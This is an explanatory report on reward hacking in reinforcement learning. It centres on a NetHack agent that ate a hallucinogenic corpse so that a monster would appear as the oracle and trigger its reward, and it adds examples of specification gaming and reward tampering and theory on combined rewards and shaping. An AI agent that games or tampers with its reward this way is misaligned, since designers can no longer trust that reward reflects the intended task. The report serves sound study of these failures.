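# Wireheading and misalignment by composition: two explanations for a reinforcement learner that exploits its reward

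## What the two explanations claim

Wireheading and misalignment by composition are two explanations for one kind of failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In this failure, the program collects plenty of reward without doing the task its designers intended. Both explanations have been applied to a 2023 case in which researchers trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack and rewarded it for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent hardly ever left the first level. Instead, it killed a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen and ate the corpse. Hallucinating makes other creatures take on random appearances, and the agent received the reward when one of them looked like the oracle.

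*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reported the behaviour and named the phenomenon behind it misalignment by composition. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro's post about the same agent, also called it wireheading. Both names can be right, because wireheading is a claim about where the exploit acts, while misalignment by composition is a claim about which training rewards caused it.

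### Rewards and what they stand in for

An agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is just a number. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, a sum of the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. The policy that training produces, called the learned policy, is often not optimal.

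A reward function maps a situation to a number, and it can be very short. In the NetHack task, it checks only whether the symbol for the oracle is in a cell near the symbol for the agent. The designers wanted the agent to travel through the dungeon and used this check as a proxy. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward. The intended reward is what the agent would get if the function measured what the designers wanted, and the observed reward is what it actually gets. Training uses only the observed reward, so it does not correct any difference between the two.

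Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks, so one diamond and two rocks should earn −1. In one version, the grid also contains two switches that set whether diamonds and rocks count as +1 or −1. With both switches at +1, the agent observes a reward of 3 for the same diamond and rocks. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the optimal policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both switches to +1 and then gather both rocks and diamonds.

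When nobody can write the rule down, designers can learn it from data, and the result is a reward model. A common recipe starts with an annotator who looks at two outcomes and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a score r for each outcome, such that the probability of preferring outcome a to outcome b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A one-point lead in score gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison. In the NetHack work, the annotator was a language model that compared pairs of the short text messages the game displays.

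Designers also add rewards together. The reward for the task itself, the extrinsic reward, may come so rarely that an agent never stumbles on it, and an intrinsic reward can fill the gap by paying for behaviour that tends to help, such as exploring. With two components r₁ and r₂, the usual composite reward is a weighted sum:

r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂

The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each component counts. If a₂ is zero, the agent trains on the first component alone. Klissarov and colleagues used this form, with the language model's reward as one component and the game's task reward as the other.

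### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking is the general term for gaining observed reward without achieving the intended result. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two types. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function as written. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of gaming. The designers of a robot arm wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The reward function measured the height accurately, but the rule was bad because it rewarded height whether or not the blocks were stacked.

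Tampering comes in two main forms. In reward-function tampering, which the switches in the rocks-and-diamonds grid allow, the agent changes the reward function, its weights or the feedback that trains it. In reward-input tampering, the agent leaves the function alone and falsifies its inputs. Everitt and Hutter give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. In another version of their grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds over its view. It then gets the highest observed reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal area.

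The same reward can be open to both gaming and tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds on a task reward plus an intrinsic reward for relieving simulated needs, including a need to pick things up. An agent could drop a key and pick it up again repeatedly, relieving the need each time. Metoyer calls this farming. It is gaming because the pick-ups happen and the reward function counts them correctly. Some agents also had an action that reset the needs to zero. Taking that action is tampering with the input because it brought relief without a pick-up.

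The distinction between gaming and tampering matters mostly because they call for different repairs. A better rule would fix the Lego arm's behavior. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* likewise treats gaming in general as solvable in principle by improving the reward model, though it leaves open whether that works in practice. A better rule helps much less against tampering, because an agent that can rewrite the rule or feed it false readings can do so however good the rule is.

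The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Everitt and Hutter also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming, since a false input makes an unaltered function give the wrong output.

The word wireheading predates both explanations. In 1953 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner were stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes when Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts. An apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself soon followed, and the rat worked at it persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a later review of this research, reports that rats will pursue such stimulation over food and water. From 1969 on, the science-fiction writer Larry Niven used "wirehead" in his stories for people addicted to a current in the brain's pleasure centre.

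AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" for agents that obtain the reward signal without bringing about the events it should track. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies it to agents that tamper with the implementation of their reward and so assign themselves high reward "by fiat". Its example is a board-game program that interferes with the sensor that counts the score. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use it for agents that manipulate the measurement process instead of optimizing the task. Some authors define the word more narrowly, but this report uses it for reward tampering of either kind, whether with the reward's implementation or with the measurement process. D'Oro's use fits this broad sense, since on D'Oro's account the NetHack agent hacked "the sensor upon which the reward is based".

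### What composition adds

Klissarov and colleagues define misalignment by composition as misaligned behaviour that emerges from optimizing a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when the agent optimizes it alone. Applying the definition to two rewards, r₁ and r₂, requires training (or at least reasoning about) an agent on r₁ alone, an agent on r₂ alone and an agent on the sum. The definition is met only if the agent trained on the sum is misaligned and the other two are not.

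An invented example shows that this can happen without tampering. A cleaning robot has two reward components, one for a clear floor and one for quiet, each scored from 0 to 10. It can take three actions.

- Vacuuming, and putting stray objects back on their shelves, scores 10 for the floor and 2 for quiet.
- Staying parked scores 0 for the floor and 10 for quiet.
- Throwing out everything on the floor, the owner's shoes and papers included, scores 8 and 8: the dust stays behind, but the job makes little noise.

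On the floor component alone, the best policy is to vacuum. On the quiet component alone, the best policy is to park, which is useless but harmless. With both weights at ½, vacuuming scores 6, parking 5 and throwing the shoes in the rubbish 8, so the robot throws the shoes away. No sensor is wrong, since the floor is clear and the house is quiet. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, vacuuming scores highest again, at 9.2 against 8 for throwing the shoes away. A claim of misalignment by composition is therefore always about particular weights as well as particular components.

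In the robot's case the optimal policy itself is bad, but the NetHack case works differently. D'Oro reports that an agent trained on the task reward alone learned nothing, and an agent trained on the language model's reward alone played sensibly and never found the oracle. Only training on the sum of the two rewards produced the hallucination trick. D'Oro counts both single-reward agents as aligned, which is a generous standard because one of them was incompetent. A hallucinated oracle would have earned the task reward in any case, but the agent trained on that reward alone never became good enough to get it. On the researchers' own reading, the language model's reward contributed capability. So "acceptable when trained on alone" describes what training produced in this case and doesn't show that the task reward was sound.

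An added reward does not by itself establish composition either. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing agent whose designers wanted it to finish the course quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The optimal policy was then to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. But an agent trained on the block reward alone would presumably circle too. If so, that one bad component is enough to explain the behaviour, without any appeal to how the rewards combine.

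### Both, either or neither

An exploit can involve tampering by the agent, result from a combination of rewards, do both, or do neither.

| | Composite cause | No composite cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Tampering** | The NetHack agent hallucinates the oracle (on D'Oro's account) | A gardening agent uses a bucket that makes every tomato plant look watered |
| **No tampering** | The invented cleaning robot throws out the owner's shoes | The robot arm flips the Lego block |

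The tomato plants come from a standard set of safety tests in small grid worlds, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits. The agent's job is to water the plants, and its reward depends on how many of them appear watered. The bucket makes the plants appear watered while they stay dry. A single reward is enough to produce this behavior, so a combination of rewards can't be the cause.

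Tampering and composition call for different evidence. An investigator can determine whether tampering occurred by studying one trained agent, provided the investigator also knows what the reward function reads and how the agent's actions change it. Studying that agent alone cannot show whether composition is responsible, because that depends on what other agents, trained on other rewards, would have done. Someone who blames tampering will protect the reward function and its inputs, while someone who blames composition will change the reward's components or their weights. Changing the components or weights may stop the agent from using the exploit without removing the vulnerability that makes it possible.

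An exploit's place in the table leaves much about it unexplained, including which reward component rewards it. In NetHack, the task reward gives 50 points when an oracle is nearby, and the language model's reward may also reward steps along the way. The component that rewards the exploit is the one that needs repair, and it is not necessarily the one whose addition led to the exploit.

The reward function alone does not explain how the learner came to exploit its reward, because the learned policy can differ from the optimal one. In Metoyer's grid worlds, the optimal policy uses the reset action once or twice per episode and still completes the task, but hardly any of the agents trained with that action completed it. An explanation based only on which policy earns the most reward would not account for this failure.

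Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their definition of reward-function tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the designers settle this by labeling the switches. NetHack has no such labels. Hallucination is an ordinary rule of the game, and any player can trigger it by eating certain corpses. It scrambles the screen, which is both the agent's view of the dungeon and the reward function's input.

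## The case report: a NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

The agent that ate the hallucinogen came from a project by Klissarov and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a language model's general knowledge could make up for NetHack's sparse rewards. Their method, Motif, turned that knowledge into a reward.

NetHack suits this purpose because it is hard. *The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, turned the 1987 game into a testbed with 93 possible actions and a set of ready-made tasks. The full game has more than 50 levels and generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot memorise a route. In the oracle task, the goal lies somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, and the agent gets no reward for coming closer. According to Klissarov and colleagues, nobody before Motif had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

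### A learned reward and a hand-written check

NetHack shows a short text message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from games that an older agent played at many stages of its training, so that both weak and strong play would appear, and drew 500,000 pairs. They then had the language model Llama 2 70B judge each pair. They prompted it to set out what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and pick the better one or answer "none". The prompt also included an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs, but did not mention the oracle.

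From these preferences, the researchers trained a reward model that gives each message m a score r(m). The message is its only input. They rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then computed the intrinsic reward:

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here ε is the median score, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, which reduces the noise from Llama's mistakes. The division cuts the reward for a message to an eighth of its first value on the second appearance and to a twenty-seventh on the third, so the total from even endless repetition would be only about 1.2 times the first reward.

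That division was essential. When the researchers removed it on a separate task, where the aim is a high game score, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with armour and weapons that its available actions did not let it use. So when they call the intrinsic reward aligned, the description applies to the reward after this processing, not to Llama's raw preferences.

The other component involved no learning at all. It is a hand-written check for the oracle's symbol in a cell near the agent's. For the oracle task, the researchers combined the two like this:

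r = 0.1 × r_int + 10 × r_task

Finding the oracle gives a task reward of 50, which adds 500 to the total. A message that scores two standard deviations above the average adds 0.2 the first time it appears. Leaving discounting aside, the agent would need 2,500 of these first appearances to match finding the oracle once. Once the agent can reach an oracle of any kind, the task reward dominates. The intrinsic reward matters most before then, when it is nearly the only guidance the agent has.

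### From yellow mold to oracle

Agents trained on this sum completed the oracle task about 30% of the time, averaged over 10 training runs with different random seeds. It looked like a breakthrough until the researchers watched the successful agents play. Klissarov and colleagues and D'Oro describe the same sequence:

1. The agent stays on the first level and runs in circles, surviving for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears. This is one particular monster among hundreds.
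2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. The game shows the abbreviation "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen.
3. It stops fighting. Normally it would attack a nearby monster, but now it stays close to one and leaves it alone.
4. The monster's displayed appearance keeps changing at random, for example into a yeti. When it takes on the oracle's appearance, the check finds the right symbol in the right place and the environment declares the task complete.

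A NetHack player commenting on D'Oro's post found the last two steps hard to believe. The game has about 385 types of monster, and the commenter calculated that the agent would have to spend around 137 turns next to a monster to have a 30% chance of hallucinating the oracle, which a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive. The commenter suggested that the check might have accepted any of the roughly 80 creatures that share the oracle's @ sign, in which case a shopkeeper on the second or third level would also have passed it.

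One of the paper's two lead authors then looked more closely at the agent's behaviour and the code. The author replied that the check does look for the oracle specifically, but that the agent could avoid the danger. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without any game time passing, so the agent can stand beside the monster and keep pressing until the oracle appears, without being attacked between presses. This corrects an important point in the paper, which describes the agent as hoping to survive the encounter, but the correction comes from a forum reply without logs or counts.

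With a one-in-385 chance per press, the agent would need 385 presses on average. By default, the environment discourages such repetition by deducting 0.001 points for any action that does not advance the game clock. But the agent would lose less than 0.4 points over 385 presses, compared with the 50 it would gain for the oracle.

Two other features of the set-up may have helped. The researchers had modified the environment so that the agent could eat the items it carried, which the standard version mostly prevented. An agent that waits for thousands of turns on one level needs food, so this change may have let it survive the wait. The reward model also gave some of its highest scores to messages that announce a kill and to two prompts about whether to eat a corpse on the floor. The agent therefore probably received intrinsic reward for some of the steps towards the hallucination. This is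 a guess, because Klissarov and colleagues do not report how much reward the agent collected along the way.

Reinforcement learning found the trick, not Llama. A reader who had talked with one of the authors said this in reply to another commenter's question. The design of Motif supports that answer, since Llama judged the messages before the agent's training began and had no part in choosing its actions.

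### What the comparison runs show

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the oracle task in several other ways.

| Training set-up | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | No success |
| Intrinsic reward alone | No success, by D'Oro's account, but sensible play |
| Sum of the two | About 30% success; the agent almost never leaves the first level |
| Sum, with no credit for success while hallucinating ("oracle-sober") | Succeeds, but less often |
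| Sum, with a reworded prompt for Llama | The agent goes down the dungeon to find the oracle |
| Sum, with the 7B or 13B version of Llama 2 | Finds the oracle much less consistently than with 70B |
| Task reward plus a standard exploration bonus | No meaningful progress |

The paper reports its main performance results over 10 seeds. It also gives learning curves for oracle-sober, the reworded prompt and the smaller models, but doesn't state the number of seeds for these.

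The agent trained on the task reward alone never came across the 50 points, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Klissarov and colleagues also tried three exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and searched over a wide range of weights. They then tried a version of Motif that ignored Llama's preferences and gave every message the same value. None of these agents made meaningful progress towards an oracle, real or hallucinated. So adding just any intrinsic reward to the oracle check does not produce the exploit, and Llama's preferences contributed something that novelty and message counts did not.

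The evidence that the intrinsic reward alone leads to good behaviour comes mostly from the game-score task. An agent trained only on the intrinsic reward killed more monsters and lived longer than one trained on the score. It also killed its pet in 33.4% of games (± 25.1), against 99.4% for the score-trained agent, which gains points by doing so. That is a big improvement, but it shows the agent is "aligned" only in comparison with the score-trained one.

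The accounts are also slightly inconsistent about whether this agent ever finds the oracle. D'Oro writes that it never does, but in the paper it does slightly better than the baselines on oracle-sober, which suggests that it occasionally reaches the real oracle.

A more serious gap is that neither account reports how often the agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone eats yellow molds or hallucinates. If it does so regularly, the agent can learn the first half of the exploit from the intrinsic reward alone, and only has to learn from the task reward to stand still afterwards. If it hardly ever does, the habit arose from training on the sum of the two rewards.

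In the **oracle-sober** version, the agent succeeds only if it stands by the oracle while not hallucinating. The intrinsic reward stays the same, and the agent trained on the sum of this and the task reward still learns to find the oracle. This is good evidence that the exploit depended on the flaw in the original check. It also shows that adding Llama's reward to a task reward can work as intended once that flaw is gone. The success rate is lower, so hallucinating an oracle was probably easier than walking to one, which may be why the original agent did it.

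Klissarov and colleagues call this version "un-hackable", which is too strong. It blocks the one hack they had found, and they do not describe inspecting the new agent's games as they did the old agent's.

The researchers changed only the instructions to Llama, keeping the flawed check and the same 500,000 pairs. They now asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message most likely to show improvement towards the goal. They also called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". Performance on the game-score task did not differ significantly between the two prompts. On the oracle task, the new prompt produced an agent that searched for the real oracle.

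So the exploit depended on both the flaw in the check and the details of the other component, where even a change that looked trivial made a difference. D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether such a system will be aligned.

That may well be right, but one pair of prompts is weak evidence for it. Training is random, and the paper does not report how many reward models the researchers trained for each prompt. Either prompt might sometimes lead to hallucination and sometimes to the stairs. To attribute the difference to the wording, one would want several reward models per prompt, several agents per reward model, and a count of how many agents hallucinated in each group.

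The success rate on this task includes hallucinated oracles, and with the 70B model the agent succeeded mainly by hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues present the 70B model's advantage over smaller language models as good performance that emerges with size, but the same curves may also show that a more capable annotator made the exploit more common. The researchers do not say how agents succeeded with the smaller models.

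The researchers varied the weight on the task reward only in the game-score task. The agent did best there with a weight near 0.1, the same as the intrinsic reward's, and as the weight increased, its score gradually fell to that of an agent trained on the score alone. For the oracle task, they report results only for a weight of 10. Since any claim about composition depends on the weights, it would be useful to know whether the agent still exploits its reward at a weight of 1 or 0.1.

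### The missing run

Klissarov and colleagues, like D'Oro, attribute the skills behind the exploit to the intrinsic reward. They argue that an agent that can do more has more ways to exploit a flawed reward. On this account the two rewards need not conflict, since the agent can use skills it learned from the intrinsic reward to get the other reward for the wrong behavior.

This explanation fits poorly with D'Oro's claim that each reward leads to aligned behaviour on its own, because that claim requires counting an incompetent agent as aligned. The paper's introduction makes a weaker claim, that an aligned intrinsic reward and a task reward together yield a misaligned agent. This version fits the evidence better because it does not call the task reward aligned, and an agent that had learned nothing could not show whether that reward was safe to optimise.

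We would want to see a competent agent trained on the oracle check alone, but Klissarov and colleagues report no such run. One could take an agent that already survives for thousands of turns and explores well, remove the intrinsic reward and continue training. If this agent learned to hallucinate, the task reward would be enough to produce the exploit in any agent capable of it, and Llama's reward would have supplied only the skill. If it went down the stairs instead, there would be a stronger case that the exploit depends on optimising the two rewards together.

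The existing results are mixed. The check gives the same 50 points for a hallucinated oracle as for a real one, and the hallucinated one seems easier to get, which favours the exploit. But the agent from the reworded prompt was competent, faced the same check and looked for the real oracle.

The answer also affects how far the case generalises. D'Oro suspects that similar failures could arise in chatbots, because developers often train them on combinations of different and possibly conflicting rewards. The worry is reasonable, but the NetHack agent is weak evidence for it, because only one of its two rewards was learned and the flaw that made the exploit rewarding was in the hand-written one.

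As of October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the hallucination result, and no published attempt at the missing run. Later work has gone in other directions:

- Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, train the reward model while the agent plays, so that they need no earlier collection of games. They report matching Motif on a range of NetHack tasks with rare rewards. A matching success rate, however, does not reveal whether an agent found an oracle or hallucinated one.
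- Klissarov et al. (2025), in *MaestroMotif*, use a language model's feedback to design a separate reward for each skill, and its ability to write code to help combine the skills.
- Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include the hallucinating agent in a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. The collection preserves researchers' accounts and does not test them.

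Cost has probably not prevented a replication. Klissarov and colleagues have released their code, Llama's annotations under both prompts, and both versions of the oracle task. Their example command trains an agent for 2 billion steps, which would take about 28 hours at the roughly 20,000 steps per second they report on a single graphics processor. Their published learning curves cover multiple seeds but show only average returns, which are the same for a real oracle and a hallucinated one. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to record whether the agent was hallucinating each time it succeeded.

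## Theory: how acceptable rewards can add up to a bad one

Nobody has yet trained a competent NetHack agent on the oracle check alone. Theory cannot predict what such an agent would do, but it does narrow down what someone who blames the sum of the two rewards has to claim. A sum can be to blame in three ways:

- **Conflict:** the optimal policy for the sum is bad, although the optimal policy for each component is fine. The invented cleaning robot that throws out its owner's shoes is an example.
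- **Supplied skill:** one component already rewards the exploit, and the other teaches the agent the skills to reach it. This is how Klissarov and colleagues explain the NetHack agent.
- **Learner failure:** the optimal policy for the sum is good, but training doesn't find it, as happened in Metoyer's grid worlds.

### When the components conflict

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies. The designer would accept A or B but not C.

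| Policy | Return on component 1 | Return on component 2 | Return on the sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable) | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B (acceptable) | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C (unacceptable) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Let w be the weight on component 1 and 1 − w the weight on component 2. Then A earns 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, B earns 10 − 8w, and C earns 7 at every weight. C beats A when w is below 0.625 and beats B when w is above 0.375, so it is optimal between those values. A designer who tests each component alone, at w = 1 and w = 0, gets A and B as the optimal policies and finds nothing wrong.

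C wins because it is a good compromise, which is usually what a designer hopes for when adding rewards. But neither component reflects what makes C unacceptable.

The calculation relies on the fact that a policy's expected return on a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of its expected returns on the components. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and these counts stay the same when the reward function changes. The expected return is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

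A policy therefore can't be optimal for the sum if another policy earns more on every component. Suppose policy D earns (6, 1). A earns more on both components, so it also earns more on the sum, whatever positive weights the designer picks. If an agent trained on the sum ends up with D, conflict between the components can't be the reason, because training missed a policy that earns more on both.

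A policy may not be optimal even if no other policy beats it on both components. For example, a policy that earns (5, 5) loses to A on component 1 and to B on component 2, but neither beats it on both. An agent that tossed a coin at the start and then followed A or B would average (6, 6). At any weight, either A or B earns at least 6 on the weighted sum, so the (5, 5) policy is never optimal. C is optimal at some weights because it earns more than the coin toss on both components.

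The same table can illustrate supplied skill if C's return on component 2 is raised from 7 to 12. C is then optimal at every weight from 0 up to about 0.77, so it is the best policy even for component 2 alone. An agent trained only on component 2 may still settle on B if it never acquires the skills that C requires. The designer approves of B and concludes that component 2 is safe. Adding component 1 then gives the agent the missing skills, and it learns C. The designer sees two good agents and a bad one, as in the conflict above, but here component 2 rewarded C most all along.

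### What "aligned alone" can mean

The phrase "aligned when optimized alone" suggests that there is nothing wrong with the components themselves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that makes it possible to check this. They compare a proxy reward with the intended reward across a set of policies. Write J(π) for the intended return of a policy π and J₁(π) for its return on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

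J(π) > J(π′) but J₁(π) < J₁(π′).

In words, the intended reward ranks π higher and the proxy ranks π′ higher. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may assign equal value to two policies that the intended reward ranks differently.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

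The following result about sums is this report's own derivation from that definition. Suppose two components are each unhackable with respect to the intended reward and have positive weights a₁ and a₂.

1. Pick any two policies with J(π) > J(π′).
2. Neither component is hackable, so neither ranks them the other way round: J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) and J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′).
3. Multiply by the weights and add: a₁J₁(π) + a₂J₂(π) ≥ a₁J₁(π′) + a₂J₂(π′).

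So the sum never ranks the worse policy strictly higher either, which makes it unhackable. The same argument works for any number of components, as long as all the weights are positive.

The result implies that if a sum of rewards gives a bad policy a higher reward than a good one, at least one component does too. The A, B, C example shows how this can go unnoticed. Component 2 gives C a reward of 7 and A only 2, and component 1 gives C 7 and B only 2, so each ranks C above an acceptable policy. Neither component led to C by itself, but only because each gives another policy an even higher reward.

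"Aligned alone" can therefore only describe the policies that agents learned from the components, not whether the components agree with the intended reward. In NetHack, if the summed reward is higher for hallucinating an oracle than for walking to the real one, then the oracle check or Llama's reward must also be higher for hallucinating. It is still an open question which of the two it is.

Hackable rewards can add up to a perfect one. For example, three rewards that each cover one room are all hackable, but with equal weights they add up to exactly what the owner wants.

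*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a related model, in which a designer cares about several attributes of the world but gives the agent a reward that covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If optimization settles on a final state, the attributes left out of the reward end up at their lowest possible values, because the agent can always reduce them further to increase something the reward covers.

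Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If we assume that no attribute can fall below zero, rewarding ad revenue alone ends with a utility of 10. Rewarding two attributes gives about 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20, so adding components helps in this case. But they find that optimizing any two of the four eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start, when diversity and well-being were high.

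#### How strict should the standard be?

The result on sums guarantees a safe sum if the components are unhackable, but Skalse and colleagues prove that such components hardly exist once policies can choose their actions at random. Over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

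For example, the cleaning robot's proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom gives 1 for cleaning the attic and kitchen, and also 1 for cleaning just the bedroom. That tie is harmless, but a little randomness breaks it. If the robot always cleans the bedroom and also cleans the attic one time in ten, it earns 1.1 on average on both the proxy and the intended reward. Cleaning the attic and kitchen still earns 1 on the proxy but 2 on the intended reward, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

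Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. Unhackable proxies that differ meaningfully from the intended reward are guaranteed to exist only for finite sets of policies, such as deterministic policies. The result on sums is nontrivial for these sets. Agents like the NetHack one learn probabilities for their actions, so it is safer to assume that every component ranks some policies differently from the intended reward.

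This makes "some component was already wrong" a fairly easy charge to make, because it will be true of nearly any reward anyone trains on, including many that never cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because the reward doesn't assign a higher value to a policy that solves climate change, although no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

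*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a looser one for proxies that correlate with the intended reward under a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less intended reward than the reference policy does. This definition compares only those two policies, regardless of how the proxy ranks the others.

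Under this definition, the result on sums fails. Suppose A and B each have an intended return of 5, C has 0 and the reference policy has 3. Component 1 leads to A and component 2 leads to B. A and B both beat the reference, so neither component is hackable if both also meet the correlation requirement. But their equally weighted sum leads to C, which falls below the reference, so the sum is hackable.

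Good rewards can thus add up to a bad one if a reward counts as good whenever optimizing it by itself produces a decent policy. This can't happen under the stricter standard that a good reward never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Klissarov and colleagues' definition of misalignment by composition is close to the weaker standard, since it concerns the behaviour that each reward leads to.

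### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Long before the work on NetHack, researchers knew that an added reward can change which policy is optimal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent meant to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. "Shaping" means adding rewards that guide the agent on its way to the task reward. At first, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

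Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small numerical example. A bicycle moves back and forth along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward step along the row. A forward step now gives 2 and a backward step still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its total reward by doing this once more before heading for the goal.

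The fix is to charge 3 for every step back as well. Forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, just as it did before there was any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

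In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent gains reward when it moves to a position with higher potential and loses that reward when it moves back.

Why does this leave the optimal policy alone? Add up the shaping rewards along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

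All the potentials except the starting state's are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The policies therefore keep their order, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

The cancellation has some conditions. In a task that never ends, the potential has to be bounded, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Otherwise the last term survives, and an agent that stops in a high-potential state keeps a bonus that other policies don't get. (With no discounting, it is also enough for all final states to share one potential, as in the bicycle example,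 where the goal has a potential of 9.)

With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes explain the result by claiming that it can't. If a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99, an agent that stands still there collects a shaping reward of 0.1 at every step. If it stays forever, its discounted total is 10, but it would also get 10 by leaving, so standing still gives it no advantage.

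Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks the potential form might change the optimal policy, unless it only rescales the original reward.

The bicycle is not a case of misalignment by composition. An agent trained only on the one-sided bonus would also circle, so one component is bad by itself, as with the boat that kept hitting the same green blocks. But by the theorem, if one component is potential-based, the sum ranks all policies in the same order as the other component does, whatever the weights. If that other component is a task reward whose optimal policy is good, the sum's optimal policy is good too, so conflict is impossible.

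Llama's reward in the NetHack project doesn't have this form. It gives the agent reward when a promising message appears, but no matching penalty when the agent loses the progress it made. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and conflict remains a possible explanation.

### Shaping can still teach an exploit

Potential-based shaping does not address supplied skill. It preserves the ranking of all policies, even when that ranking is bad. If the oracle check rewards a hallucinated oracle more than a real one, it will still do so after shaping. Shaping is meant to help agents find rewards they would otherwise miss, so good shaping makes the agent more likely to find the reward for hallucinating an oracle.

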